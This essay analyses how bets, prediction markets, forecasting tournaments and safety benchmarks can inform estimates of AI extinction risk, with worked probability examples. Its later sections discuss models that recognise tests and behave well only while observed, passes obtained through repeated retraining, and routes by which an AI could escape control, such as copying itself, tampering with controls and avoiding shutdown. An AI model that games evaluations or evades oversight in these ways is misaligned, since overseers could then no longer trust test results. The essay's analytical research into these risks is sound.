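The answer depends heavily on how much she wants the money now, which an outsider can't see. If a bank would lend her the money at 5%, she should borrow from it instead, whatever she thinks about AI, because extinction would cancel that debt too.

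The public record of the bets is also less informative than it looks. Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit both streaks by betting that the world would end. He said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. Some readers thought the outcome would depend mostly on whether anyone remembered to settle up in 2030. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how seriously he took AI risk.

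An earlier bet makes Colbourn's motives clearer. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo describes giving Colbourn €10,000 in 2024 in return for €20,000 if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo wanted more money to donate to animal welfare. He calculated that a donation made after the bet settled had to be about 1.2 times as large to do as much good, so the bet was worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000.

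Colbourn wanted his share for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. That makes it harder to infer his beliefs from the terms of the bet. Someone who thinks €10,000 might help prevent extinction now would accept a poor interest rate even if she thought extinction fairly unlikely.

A lender who doubts that he will be repaid can ask for collateral. But a pessimist with spare savings can simply spend them instead of borrowing, and one without savings may be unable to assure the optimist of repayment. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn would do better to donate his own money than to lock up twice as much to receive the same sum. Colbourn replied that the only loans he could get were secured by cryptocurrency, cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive.

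Caplan still thinks that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This doesn't prove much. Scrooge McDuck points out that massive debt is usually a bad idea even for people with short timelines, because it harms them if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance is, by their own estimate, as likely as not to survive and still owe the money.

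An older, less famous bet has a better design. In a comment on Caplan's post, a reader called entirelyuseless said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a misaligned superintelligent AI and the world is *not* destroyed. He owes nothing merely because AI is slow to arrive. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to profit if he thinks this combination has less than a 1% chance. The odds therefore give some evidence of his view of misaligned superintelligence, but they don't show how much of that low probability reflects doubt that anyone will build it.

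### Betting on events that leave somebody to pay

People who fear AI could also take advantage of the distortion in market prices by betting on policies that tend to go with survival, such as an American moratorium on new datacentres, a federal AI safety law or a serious agreement between the United States and China. If a pessimist bets on a moratorium and loses, she probably had little time left to spend the money, and if she wins, she has more money in a world where she expects to live longer.

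Suppose she gives the moratorium a 20% chance, and puts the risk of extinction before settlement at 10% if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. By her estimates, the moratorium passes and humans survive in 18% of worlds, and humans survive in 58% of worlds overall. If she wouldn't otherwise have spent the stake before settlement, she can pay up to 18/58 of a dollar, or 31 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, even though she gives it only a 20% chance. Her opponent only has to think the moratorium is unlikely, and doesn't need strong opinions about AI.

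But an opponent who sees her pay 31 cents learns very little about her fear of AI, because she might think that the moratorium has a 31% chance of passing. To demonstrate her belief in extinction, she would also have to state her honest forecast of the policy, and the bet would not prove that this forecast was sincere. If many people bet this way, the price would also stop being a reliable forecast of whether the moratorium will pass.

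The bet also relies on money being more useful in the safer worlds. This is plausible if the bettor wants to spend it on herself, though a well-aligned superintelligence might make almost everything so cheap that her winnings would hardly matter. If she wants to spend it on reducing risk, she needs it most in worlds where the outcome is still undecided. Her money might achieve little if policy is excellent, because little work remains, or if politics fails completely, because the work has no hope of succeeding. It isn't obvious which side of the bet this favours.

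A more practical drawback is that betting $100 on a moratorium lets its opponents win up to $100 by blocking it, and ties up money the bettor could have spent campaigning for it.

Other proposals are tied more closely to the disaster. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* mentions economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges from a catastrophe. The price of a ticket should rise with the risk, and some buyers would get their payoff during the disaster. This might work for a nuclear winter that took years to kill everyone, if the guards still honoured the tickets.

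The post argues that markets have a deeper weakness. Traders who overestimate the risk of extinction lose money year after year, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, and may lose nothing even then. Over time, the first group is driven out of the market and the second remains, even if some of its members are badly wrong. The post therefore suggests markets on near misses, such as asteroids that pass inside the Moon's orbit or accidents in biological laboratories. These happen often enough that traders would lose money for errors in either direction.

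Scrooge McDuck tried something similar with Manifold markets on AI disasters of different sizes. In many kinds of disaster, including plagues and wars, larger events are rarer in a fairly regular way, so the prices for smaller death tolls might help us estimate the chance of a very large one. Traders can usually still collect their winnings after a disaster that kills a few thousand people. But many people who expect extinction don't expect a gradual build-up to it. On their view, AI might kill hardly anyone before it kills everyone, in which case low prices on small disasters would be accurate but no help in estimating the risk of extinction. Small disasters can also be hard to classify. A reader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, and Scrooge McDuck had no settled answer.

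### Markets that leave extinction out on purpose

If extinction would cancel the bets anyway, a market's rules can state this explicitly. Conditional markets have long had rules of this kind. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board running two markets on the company's share price, one where all bets are cancelled unless Elon Musk is fired and another where they are cancelled unless he stays. Replacing "Musk is fired" with "humanity survives" produces a survival-conditional market.

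In Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders bet on what will have prevented an AI catastrophe. The premise in its description is that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default. If humanity is unambiguously extinct, the market resolves "not applicable". In July 2025 the prices were 42% for an AI winter, 30% for benign superintelligence, 15% for an effective international moratorium and 13% for anything else.

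The labels are broader than they sound. The creator later ruled that "benign superintelligence" will win if a superintelligence exists and humanity isn't extinct, even if the AI is malign and has killed a great many people. "AI winter" will win if humans are alive and there is neither superintelligence nor significant political restraint on AI, even if superintelligence still looks close, so the 42% was not a forecast that AI progress would stall.

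The 30% also doesn't measure how likely humanity is to survive superintelligence. Suppose that only superintelligence can cause extinction, and that the price equals the probability that superintelligence arrives, given that humanity survives. If extinction has a 3% chance, humanity survives superintelligence in 29.1% of all worlds and dies from it in 3%, so superintelligence is benign in about 91% of the worlds where it arrives. If extinction has a 30% chance, the figures are 21% and 30%, and superintelligence is benign in only 41% of those worlds. The same price is consistent with both cases, so anyone using this market to forecast alignment needs an estimate of extinction risk from another source.

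Metaculus asked its forecasters to make a similar assumption in 2024. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* introduced questions about the world five years after AGI, "assuming that humans are not extinct", on subjects such as poverty and nuclear deterrence. If the 2% forecast on the extinction question is right, a 50% forecast that assumes survival becomes a 49% chance that the event happens and humans survive, a difference hardly worth correcting. The announcement's author put the chance of doom at around 60%. If that meant extinction within the five years, the 50% would become 20%.

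Another approach is to ask survivors what the risk was. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* promises a poll of experts that year, possibly including superintelligences, on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. One commenter objected that hindsight would distort the answers. If AGI always causes extinction, the only people left to poll will be in worlds where nobody built it, and they may well conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Another commenter replied that people have estimated the risk of events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias.

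Manifold's *If humanity survives this century* tries to correct for hindsight. It treats the risk like the unknown bias of a coin and asks future experts for the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about such a bias. The first parameter goes up by one for each survival observed, and the second by one for each extinction. Suppose an expert would have started with 3 and 1, which gives a 75% chance of survival. After humanity survives, her parameters are 4 and 1, which gives 80%. Subtracting one from the first parameter recovers the 75%. This works if the experts learned from survival exactly as the formula assumes, but it can't remove anything else they have come to believe because their world happened to survive.

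### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, so it didn't have to wait to see whether humanity went extinct. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier, mostly short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risk. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

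*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the two kinds of reward. For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute would give prizes for accuracy after those dates. Participants also had to predict their peers' forecasts and earned rewards for doing so accurately, a method called reciprocal scoring. The institute relied on this method for dates after 2030.

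The great advantage of reciprocal scoring is speed. Karger and his co-authors explain that a team can learn within days how well it predicted another team's forecast of events 25 years away. Teams are paid while everyone is still alive, so extinction no longer removes any worlds from the calculation.

One weakness of the method is that it rewards people for predicting the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but expects everyone else to answer 1% should predict 1% for the others. Karger and colleagues try to design the rules so that the best strategy is to study the question and predict what other thoughtful people will conclude. This works only if they prevent collusion and lazy guessing, and they treat the results as a second-best measure. In the tournament, participants stated their own beliefs separately, so the pessimist could report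 30% as her own view without hurting her reciprocal score, but that score didn't directly reward her for reporting it honestly.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported median estimates for AI, counting any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. They also separated out the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's answers.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
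|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| All AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The people who were best at predicting the others were less worried about extinction. If that skill carries over to predicting the world, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates of extinction risk. But the top group of experts contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, whose opinions they may simply have known from years of talking about forecasts.

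Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI. It doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the best scorers were below the medians for 2100. If people had merely assumed that others agreed with them, the best scorers would have been those whose own views were close to the medians.

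Later results haven't settled who deserves more trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year.

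In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander concluded that the incentive to answer zero didn't explain the low extinction forecasts, although his own estimate of 33% for AI gave him a reason to hope it did. Most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and guesses about what others would say. The tournament was mainly a way to ask people with good records for their honest opinions. The probabilities were also so low that forecasters had little to gain by shading them, because humanity's survival to 2100 would barely help show whether 0.4% or 3% was the better forecast.

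The Brier score supports his last point. If forecasts were scored only when humanity survived, a person who believed the risk was 3% would lower her expected penalty by less than 0.001 by reporting zero. For someone who believed it was 33%, the reduction would be about 0.07, so the argument is weaker for any participants who privately thought the risk was high. The published medians wouldn't reveal whether those participants had lowered their answers. But the superforecasters and the experts faced the same rewards, so the rewards can't easily explain why their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

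Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster, who said that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was mostly hype and that he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A follow-up survey suggests that doubts about progress don't fully explain the disagreement. Among superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to only 1% when the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

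Metaculus offers a rough comparison with the tournament. Its forecasters earn points only if someone survives, so they have more reason to answer zero than the tournament's participants did. Yet the institute quoted a Metaculus estimate of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' estimate. The two groups differ in many ways, and Alexander thinks Metaculus may attract people who already worry about these risks. These differences seem to have affected the estimates more than the way forecasters were rewarded.

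## Which benchmark results change an estimate of extinction risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate hardly changed either group's estimate. Test results might change their minds where debate did not. A benchmark is informative about extinction to the extent that a forecaster expects its result to change her probability of extinction.

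A forecaster can't expect a benchmark result to raise or lower her estimate of extinction risk on average. If she thought the result would make her more worried on average, she should already be more worried. The possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, so a benchmark's informativeness is the average size of the change. Informativeness differs from decision value, because a result can change her forecast without changing what anyone does.

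### A benchmark that a model can pass or fail

Suppose a company's alignment methods are equally likely to hold or break down as its AI becomes more powerful. The probability of extinction is 0.1 if they hold and 0.7 if they break down. The company can run a safety benchmark today, which its model will pass with probability 0.8 if the methods will hold and 0.4 if they will break down. With these invented numbers, 100 equally likely worlds divide as follows.

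| | Worlds | Humans go extinct | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods hold, model passes | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Methods hold, model fails | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Methods break down, model passes | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Methods break down, model fails | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Before the test, the forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.40. The model passes in 60 of 100 worlds, and 18 of those end in extinction, so a pass lowers the estimate to 0.30. It fails in the other 40, and 22 of those end in extinction, so a fail raises the estimate to 0.55. The estimate therefore has a 0.6 probability of falling 10 points and a 0.4 probability of rising 15 points, so the average size of the change is 12 points.

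There is a shortcut to the same answer. If h is the probability that the methods hold, and the result is connected to extinction only through the methods, then

expected change = 2 × h(1 − h) × (difference in pass rates) × (difference in risk)

which here is 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. If any of these factors is zero, the benchmark is uninformative about extinction. That happens when the forecaster is already certain about the methods, when models pass equally often whether or not the methods will hold, or when extinction is equally likely either way.

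If we count only the 60 worlds where humanity survives, the risk of extinction is zero whether the result is a pass or a fail, so the benchmark provides no information about that risk. The company's methods also look better than they are. They hold in 45 of the 60 worlds, so their chance of holding rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the expected pass rate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, even though nobody has run a test or learned anything about the methods.

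Counting only the worlds where humanity survives also makes a fail look less serious. Across all worlds, the methods hold in 10 of the 40 where the model fails, or 25%. Among the worlds where humanity survives, they hold in 9 of 18, or 50%. A regulator who used the second figure would think a failing model's methods were twice as likely to hold as they are.

A catastrophe-removed forecast, which supposes that AI couldn't kill anyone, avoids this distortion because the methods would still hold with probability 0.5 and the model would still pass with probability 0.6. But the estimated extinction risk would again be zero whatever the benchmark result, so a forecaster who wants to learn about extinction from a benchmark has to include the extinction worlds.

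### What forecasters expect to change their minds

An average change in percentage points is a poor way to compare people who start far apart. Someone whose estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.1% has halved it, but has moved by only a tenth of a point. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain a measure that allows for this. It uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for an event with probability p is

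H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at one bit, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the forecaster is certain. A question's score is the share of her entropy about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. A question whose answer would settle whether AI will cause extinction would score 100%.

The invented benchmark scores a surprisingly low 4.6%, which is the share of the uncertainty it removes, even though it changes the risk estimate by 12 points on average. Entropy is 0.971 bits at a risk of 0.40, and it averages 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.993 = 0.926 bits after the result. A score of 5% is still respectable, because even a perfect test of whether the methods will hold would score only about 30%. Humanity might survive even if the methods fail, or die out even if they hold.

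The Forecasting Research Institute first used the measure in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in spring 2023. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited new public and political attention to AI risk rather than the skeptics' arguments.

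The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point.

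That figure comes from one pair of participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and Yael 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake's estimate would barely change whether or not METR found these abilities. If METR found them, Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. The expected narrowing depends on METR being more likely not to find these abilities.

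The 5% figure also depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. Yael gave "yes" a 31.5% chance, which makes the expected gap 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as the starting gap. The two match because Yael can't expect Yael's own estimate to fall. The 5% appears only because Blake gave "yes" a lower chance, 15%, and the study used a compromise between the two forecasts.

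Very low estimates also limit how much anyone can expect to learn. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would mean 0.1% was already too low. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate to 1% if METR had found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening. Such an unexpected finding could still matter a great deal.

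Good news about alignment would mostly change the concerned group's estimates. Their median would fall to 2% if a panel of experts agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, while the skeptics' median would stay at 0.1%. The concerned median would fall to 8% if a language model never described violence, whatever the prompt, and still worked well on other tasks. Unlike an ordinary safety benchmark, this question also required strong theoretical grounds for believing that the model would never fail. Several participants said it was this requirement that would reassure them, because meeting it would mean that researchers understood language models far better.

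Some participants also assumed survival when they had not been asked to. One concerned participant, called Xander, took a year of economic growth above 15% to mean that AGI already existed and had not killed everyone that year, and so lowered the risk estimate to "maybe 25%". The estimate fell because of the survival, not the growth. The same thing can happen with any question that living people have to settle, including the one about METR.

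### Questions drawn from interviews

In the institute's other study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name reasonably likely events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. They then turned the suggestions into 75 precise forecasting questions.

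Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers selected a small subset for fuller forecasts. Eleven concerned experts answered randomly selected questions from most of that subset. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%. As in the tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000.

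The superforecasters' highest score was 6.34%, for a scenario in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat. One forecaster's strong opinion accounted for much of that score. The experts' highest score was 14.71%, for a scenario in which no AI system by 2070 both performs well on tests of general ability and shows good signs of alignment. Those signs include scores on alignment benchmarks and the confidence of safety researchers.

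The experts' top question is the best evidence in either study that alignment benchmarks could matter to a forecast of extinction, but it isn't strong evidence, because only six experts answered it, the benchmarks were only one part of it, and the differences between questions were not statistically significant. The superforecasters gave it a score of 0.37%. On average, they thought that having no aligned AGI by 2070 would make extinction less likely, whereas the experts thought it would make extinction more likely. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world with no aligned AGI probably has no AGI at all. An announcement only that no AI system had met the standard would therefore omit the most important fact, which is whether powerful systems had failed the alignment tests or nobody had built any.

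The experts also expected to learn more from later events. Their questions about 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those about 2030. This is a problem for anyone who expects AGI soon, because the most informative results might arrive too late to act on.

### Results that change dates more than outcomes

Many of the most popular AI forecasts are about capabilities, but questions about capabilities scored poorly in both studies. In the adversarial collaboration, a question about AI coding had a median score of 0.48% in the concerned group, and one about AI solving new mathematical problems had 0.29%. Both scored zero among the skeptics. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such problems by 2030 and about 24% if it didn't. AI systems have since solved many well-known open problems in mathematics. Based on these figures, that news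 alone should hardly change an estimate of extinction risk.

McCaslin and colleagues found something similar when they compared their questions with popular ones from forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average about nine times as informative to the superforecasters. Popular questions about language models playing chess and AI making films scored 0.00%. People may care about those events for their own sake, but a milestone's popularity is a poor guide to how much we can learn from it about extinction.

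Capability results, such as METR's time-horizon measurements, can be very informative about when AI will reach a given ability but much less informative about what will happen as a result. The 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach a 40-hour working week around July 2028. If it doubles every four months, it will get there around August 2027. A few more measurements could show which pace is closer to the truth and move a forecast by almost a year. They wouldn't show whether an AI that can do a week's work will do what its developers intend.

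A benchmark result's effect on estimated extinction risk depends on the deadline. Suppose a surprising time-horizon result raises the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 in the first worked example from 0.6 to 0.8, while the chance that AGI, if it arrives, kills everyone by then stays at 0.5. The risk of extinction by the end of 2035 rises from 0.30 to 0.40. But if AGI is certain to arrive eventually and is equally dangerous whenever it comes, the chance that it ever causes extinction stays at 0.5, because the result changes only when AGI is expected. A forecaster who counted only worlds with survivors would raise her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 0.43 to 0.67, but her estimate of extinction risk would stay at zero.

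An earlier date could still make the outcome worse by leaving less time for safety research. If METR had found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, Xander would have raised a 35% estimate to 45% because of shorter timelines. Another concerned participant thought such a finding would also make a serious political response more likely, and wasn't sure which effect would be larger. A skeptic expected people to strengthen their safeguards. The measurement can't show whether governments and companies would respond in these ways.

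Of METR's two kinds of result, a longer time horizon mainly changes estimates of when AI will be able to do certain work. The other kind, evidence that a model can escape human control, is also a capability result, but it is much more closely connected to how people might lose control, which probably explains why it did better in the study.

### When a pass stops being evidence

Safety benchmarks should be more informative about outcomes, as long as models built on bad methods fail them more often. An AI that recognises a test could remove this difference by behaving well only during the test. In the invented example, suppose this raises the pass rate of models whose methods will break down from 0.4 to 0.7. A pass now lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.38, a fail raises it to 0.46, and the expected change drops from 12 points to 3. If the pass rate reaches 0.8, the benchmark provides no information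 about the risk.

AI models have been noticing tests for some time. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described a model that remarked, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, that it might be in a test of whether it would abandon its main goal. He saw much stronger signs in OpenAI's o3, and some alignment training at least doubled how often they appeared. This is worrying because training meant to make a model safer may also have made its safety harder to measure. But a model that mentions a test may not behave differently as a result, so these figures don't show how much pass rates have changed.

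Developers can make a benchmark less informative even if the model doesn't notice that it is being tested. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a system card, the report a company publishes about a new model. The card describes running the same tests on many versions of the model during training and using the results to guide further training. The company apparently continues until a version passes enough of the tests, then releases it. The released model is bound to pass most of them, so nostalgebraist doubts that passing is still evidence of alignment.

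Repeated attempts make a pass much less informative in the invented example. Suppose the company can retrain and retest up to five times, and each attempt is independent but uses the same underlying methods. A model whose methods will hold is almost certain to pass at least once, but one whose methods will break down also has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). A pass therefore lowers the risk only from 0.40 to 0.39. Five failures in a row would raise it to 0.70, but they happen in only about 4% of worlds. Real retraining might improve the methods, which would make a later pass more informative, but readers couldn't tell from the published score whether the model was better or just lucky. The company would have to report the failed attempts too, or keep some tests out of the retraining process entirely.

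Researchers disagree about how bad the problem will become. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, the research group CaML describes putting 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers before inviting the wider community to vote. One statement was that benchmarks will become useless because AIs can tell when they are being evaluated. CaML meant mainly safety and alignment benchmarks, and by "useless" it meant that people should no longer treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside evaluation. Voters in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* were asked to consider roughly the next two years and to give their degree of agreement as a probability.

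Most people who explained their answers under the poll rejected the statement as too sweeping. Several pointed out that an AI can't fake a correct answer to a hard problem that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. It could pretend to be less capable than it is, but one commenter saw no obvious reason for it to do so. The same commenter thought alignment benchmarks would become useless, because an AI can change its behaviour or hide its motives when it knows people are watching. The commenters were self-selected, so their comments are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

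One proposed remedy is to build tests from real user data, so that even a very capable AI can't be sure whether it is being tested. Another commenter replied that this uncertainty might be enough to spoil the results. A model that assigns a 30% chance to being tested may behave better than one that assigns no chance. But this spoils the benchmark only if the model's suspicion differs between testing and ordinary use. If it is equally suspicious in both, it should behave equally well in both, and the test would still predict its behaviour.

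One commenter said his answer to the poll could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how many benchmarks had to become useless, how useless, and by when. The expected change in risk is a more precise measure of usefulness. By that measure, a benchmark can lose three-quarters of its value, as in the example with the 0.7 pass rate, and still be useful.

### Tests under human control and worlds without it

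Nobody can run a benchmark on an AI that has taken control from humans. The worlds that matter most to a forecast of extinction may therefore be ones where AI systems face choices that no test has given them. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect this kind of risk, whether or not it exists.

"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" examines how anyone could find out whether almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. The paper calls this claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It takes no position on whether the claim is true.

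We can't test extinction risk with a direct experiment, because it might kill everyone. Indirect experiments usually require powerful AI, so if the danger is real, running them increases it. That leaves theoretical models, but a simple model will probably leave out whatever makes the danger plausible. The paper compares this to asking whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. We can't answer that with a model in which the Moon stays still, however carefully we analyse it.

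A useful model of extinction from AI can't include "help" and "harm" as labelled actions, because part of the argument for extinction risk is that people can't specify such ideas precisely. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The AI must also have at least one way around its restrictions, such as persuading people to act for it, copying itself, tampering with its controls or doing something its designers didn't foresee. Finally, the people who built the model must have made a real attempt to represent the world accurately.

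Each feature makes the model harder to analyse. Nobody can calculate an AI's best strategy in the real world, which has all of the features. We can calculate it in many simple games, but they lack the features. If no model has the features and is still simple enough for this calculation, we can't settle the question with theory, and experiments are too dangerous.

Most safety benchmarks fall well short of this list. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window has had no chance to take over a power station or copy itself to another computer. But the paper's conclusion is weaker than its title may suggest. Kovarik and colleagues say only that a sufficiently realistic model might be too complex to solve, and they allow that researchers could divide the problem into smaller parts and learn something from each. Their claim also concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which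 may never exist. An environment too complicated for a proof could still be useful for experiments.

A forecast doesn't need proof either. In the invented example, the benchmark changed the estimated risk from 0.40 to 0.30 or 0.55 without any AI gaining or losing control. This required only that models whose methods would later break down failed the benchmark more often than other models. The argument against benchmarks succeeds if good and bad methods produce the same behaviour until humans lose control, but not if bad methods tend to show weaknesses earlier, when people put the AI in situations unlike those it met in training.

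People can look for such weaknesses on a small scale. One of the paper's examples is Coast Runners, a boat-racing game with a well-known exploit in which the AI goes in circles. The AI's designers hadn't foreseen this, so the game has one feature on the list to a limited degree. But it has no realistic version of extinction, because the worst outcome is a crashed boat.

A test is more useful for estimating extinction risk if it is unlike the model's training. A model could score well on a familiar test either because training changed how it behaves in general or because it was trained on similar questions, and only an unfamiliar test would show which.

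In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants did expect to learn something from tests under human control. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to about 23% if neither METR nor a similar group had found by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even a finding that AI could do these things would have slightly reassured one participant, because it would mean people were testing well enough to reveal the danger. These answers show how the participants would interpret the tests, but can't show that their interpretation is right.

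An AI waiting for a chance to escape human control might do well on every test until that chance came. But researchers can measure how an AI's behaviour changes as situations become less familiar. If an alignment method keeps working as situations get further from the training data, a forecaster has some reason to lower her estimate of extinction risk. She has a better reason to raise it if the method fails as soon as the questions stop resembling that data.

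## What having survived so far tells a forecaster

Some people find it reassuring that AI hasn't killed everyone so far. Others think this means nothing, because nobody would be here to notice if it had.

This dispute is about survival up to the present, whereas a survival-conditional forecast assumes survival to some future date. Every forecaster conditions on people being alive today, because she knows they are. Similarly, a life insurer pricing a policy for a 70-year-old ignores everyone who died younger. But if it also ignored the customers who will die before 90, it would expect to pay no claims until then. All 100 worlds in the first worked example have people in them today. Removing the 30 where everyone is dead by the end of 2035 is a further, optional step.

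### What survivors find in the record

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that being alive today may distort our view of the past. Scientists estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth partly by counting craters. They could never find a recent crater from an impact that killed everyone, so the record can't include the worst cases. The title refers to this hidden part of the past.

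Let P be the probability that a certain catastrophe happened in some past period, and let Q be the probability that it would have killed all observers. (In the paper, Q is the probability that people survive.) The catastrophe happened and left survivors with probability P(1 − Q). Observers exist today unless it happened and killed them all, so they exist with probability 1 − PQ. Dividing the first by the second gives

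P(catastrophe in the record | observers today) = P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The paper's example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 0.5 probability of happening (P) and a 0.9 probability of killing everyone if it does (Q). Imagine 100 planets like ours. The eruption happens on 50 of them and kills everyone on 45. That leaves 55 planets with observers, who find traces of an eruption on only 5, or 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches 1, the share of surviving observers who find traces of an eruption falls to zero, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

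The paper applies the argument mainly to natural dangers whose frequency we estimate from evidence on Earth, such as impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from elsewhere is much less affected. For example, astronomers can use what they know about nearby stars to estimate the chance that a passing black hole will destroy the Earth. The paper mentions AI as a possible cause of extinction, but says that we can rarely learn much from deep history about dangers that people create. Anyone who dismisses AI's clean record on these grounds is extending the argument to a case the paper didn't analyse.

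### Why the distortion cancels out

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The factor of 5.5 compares a known danger with what survivors will find in their record, whereas a forecaster knows the record and is trying to estimate the danger.

Suppose a planet is equally likely to be dangerous (P = 0.5) or safe (P = 0.1). On either kind of planet, an eruption has a 0.9 chance of killing everyone. The table shows what happens on 100 planets of each kind.

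| | Dangerous planets | Safe planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, with survivors | 5 | 1 |
| Eruption, no survivors | 45 | 9 |

Someone who finds an eruption in her planet's past should think the planet is probably dangerous, since five of the six planets with such a record are. If eruptions were harmless, 50 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones would have that record, which is again five in six. Deadly eruptions remove nine-tenths of each group, so the proportion stays the same. Someone who finds no eruption should put the chance that her planet is dangerous at 50/140, or 36%, however deadly eruptions are.

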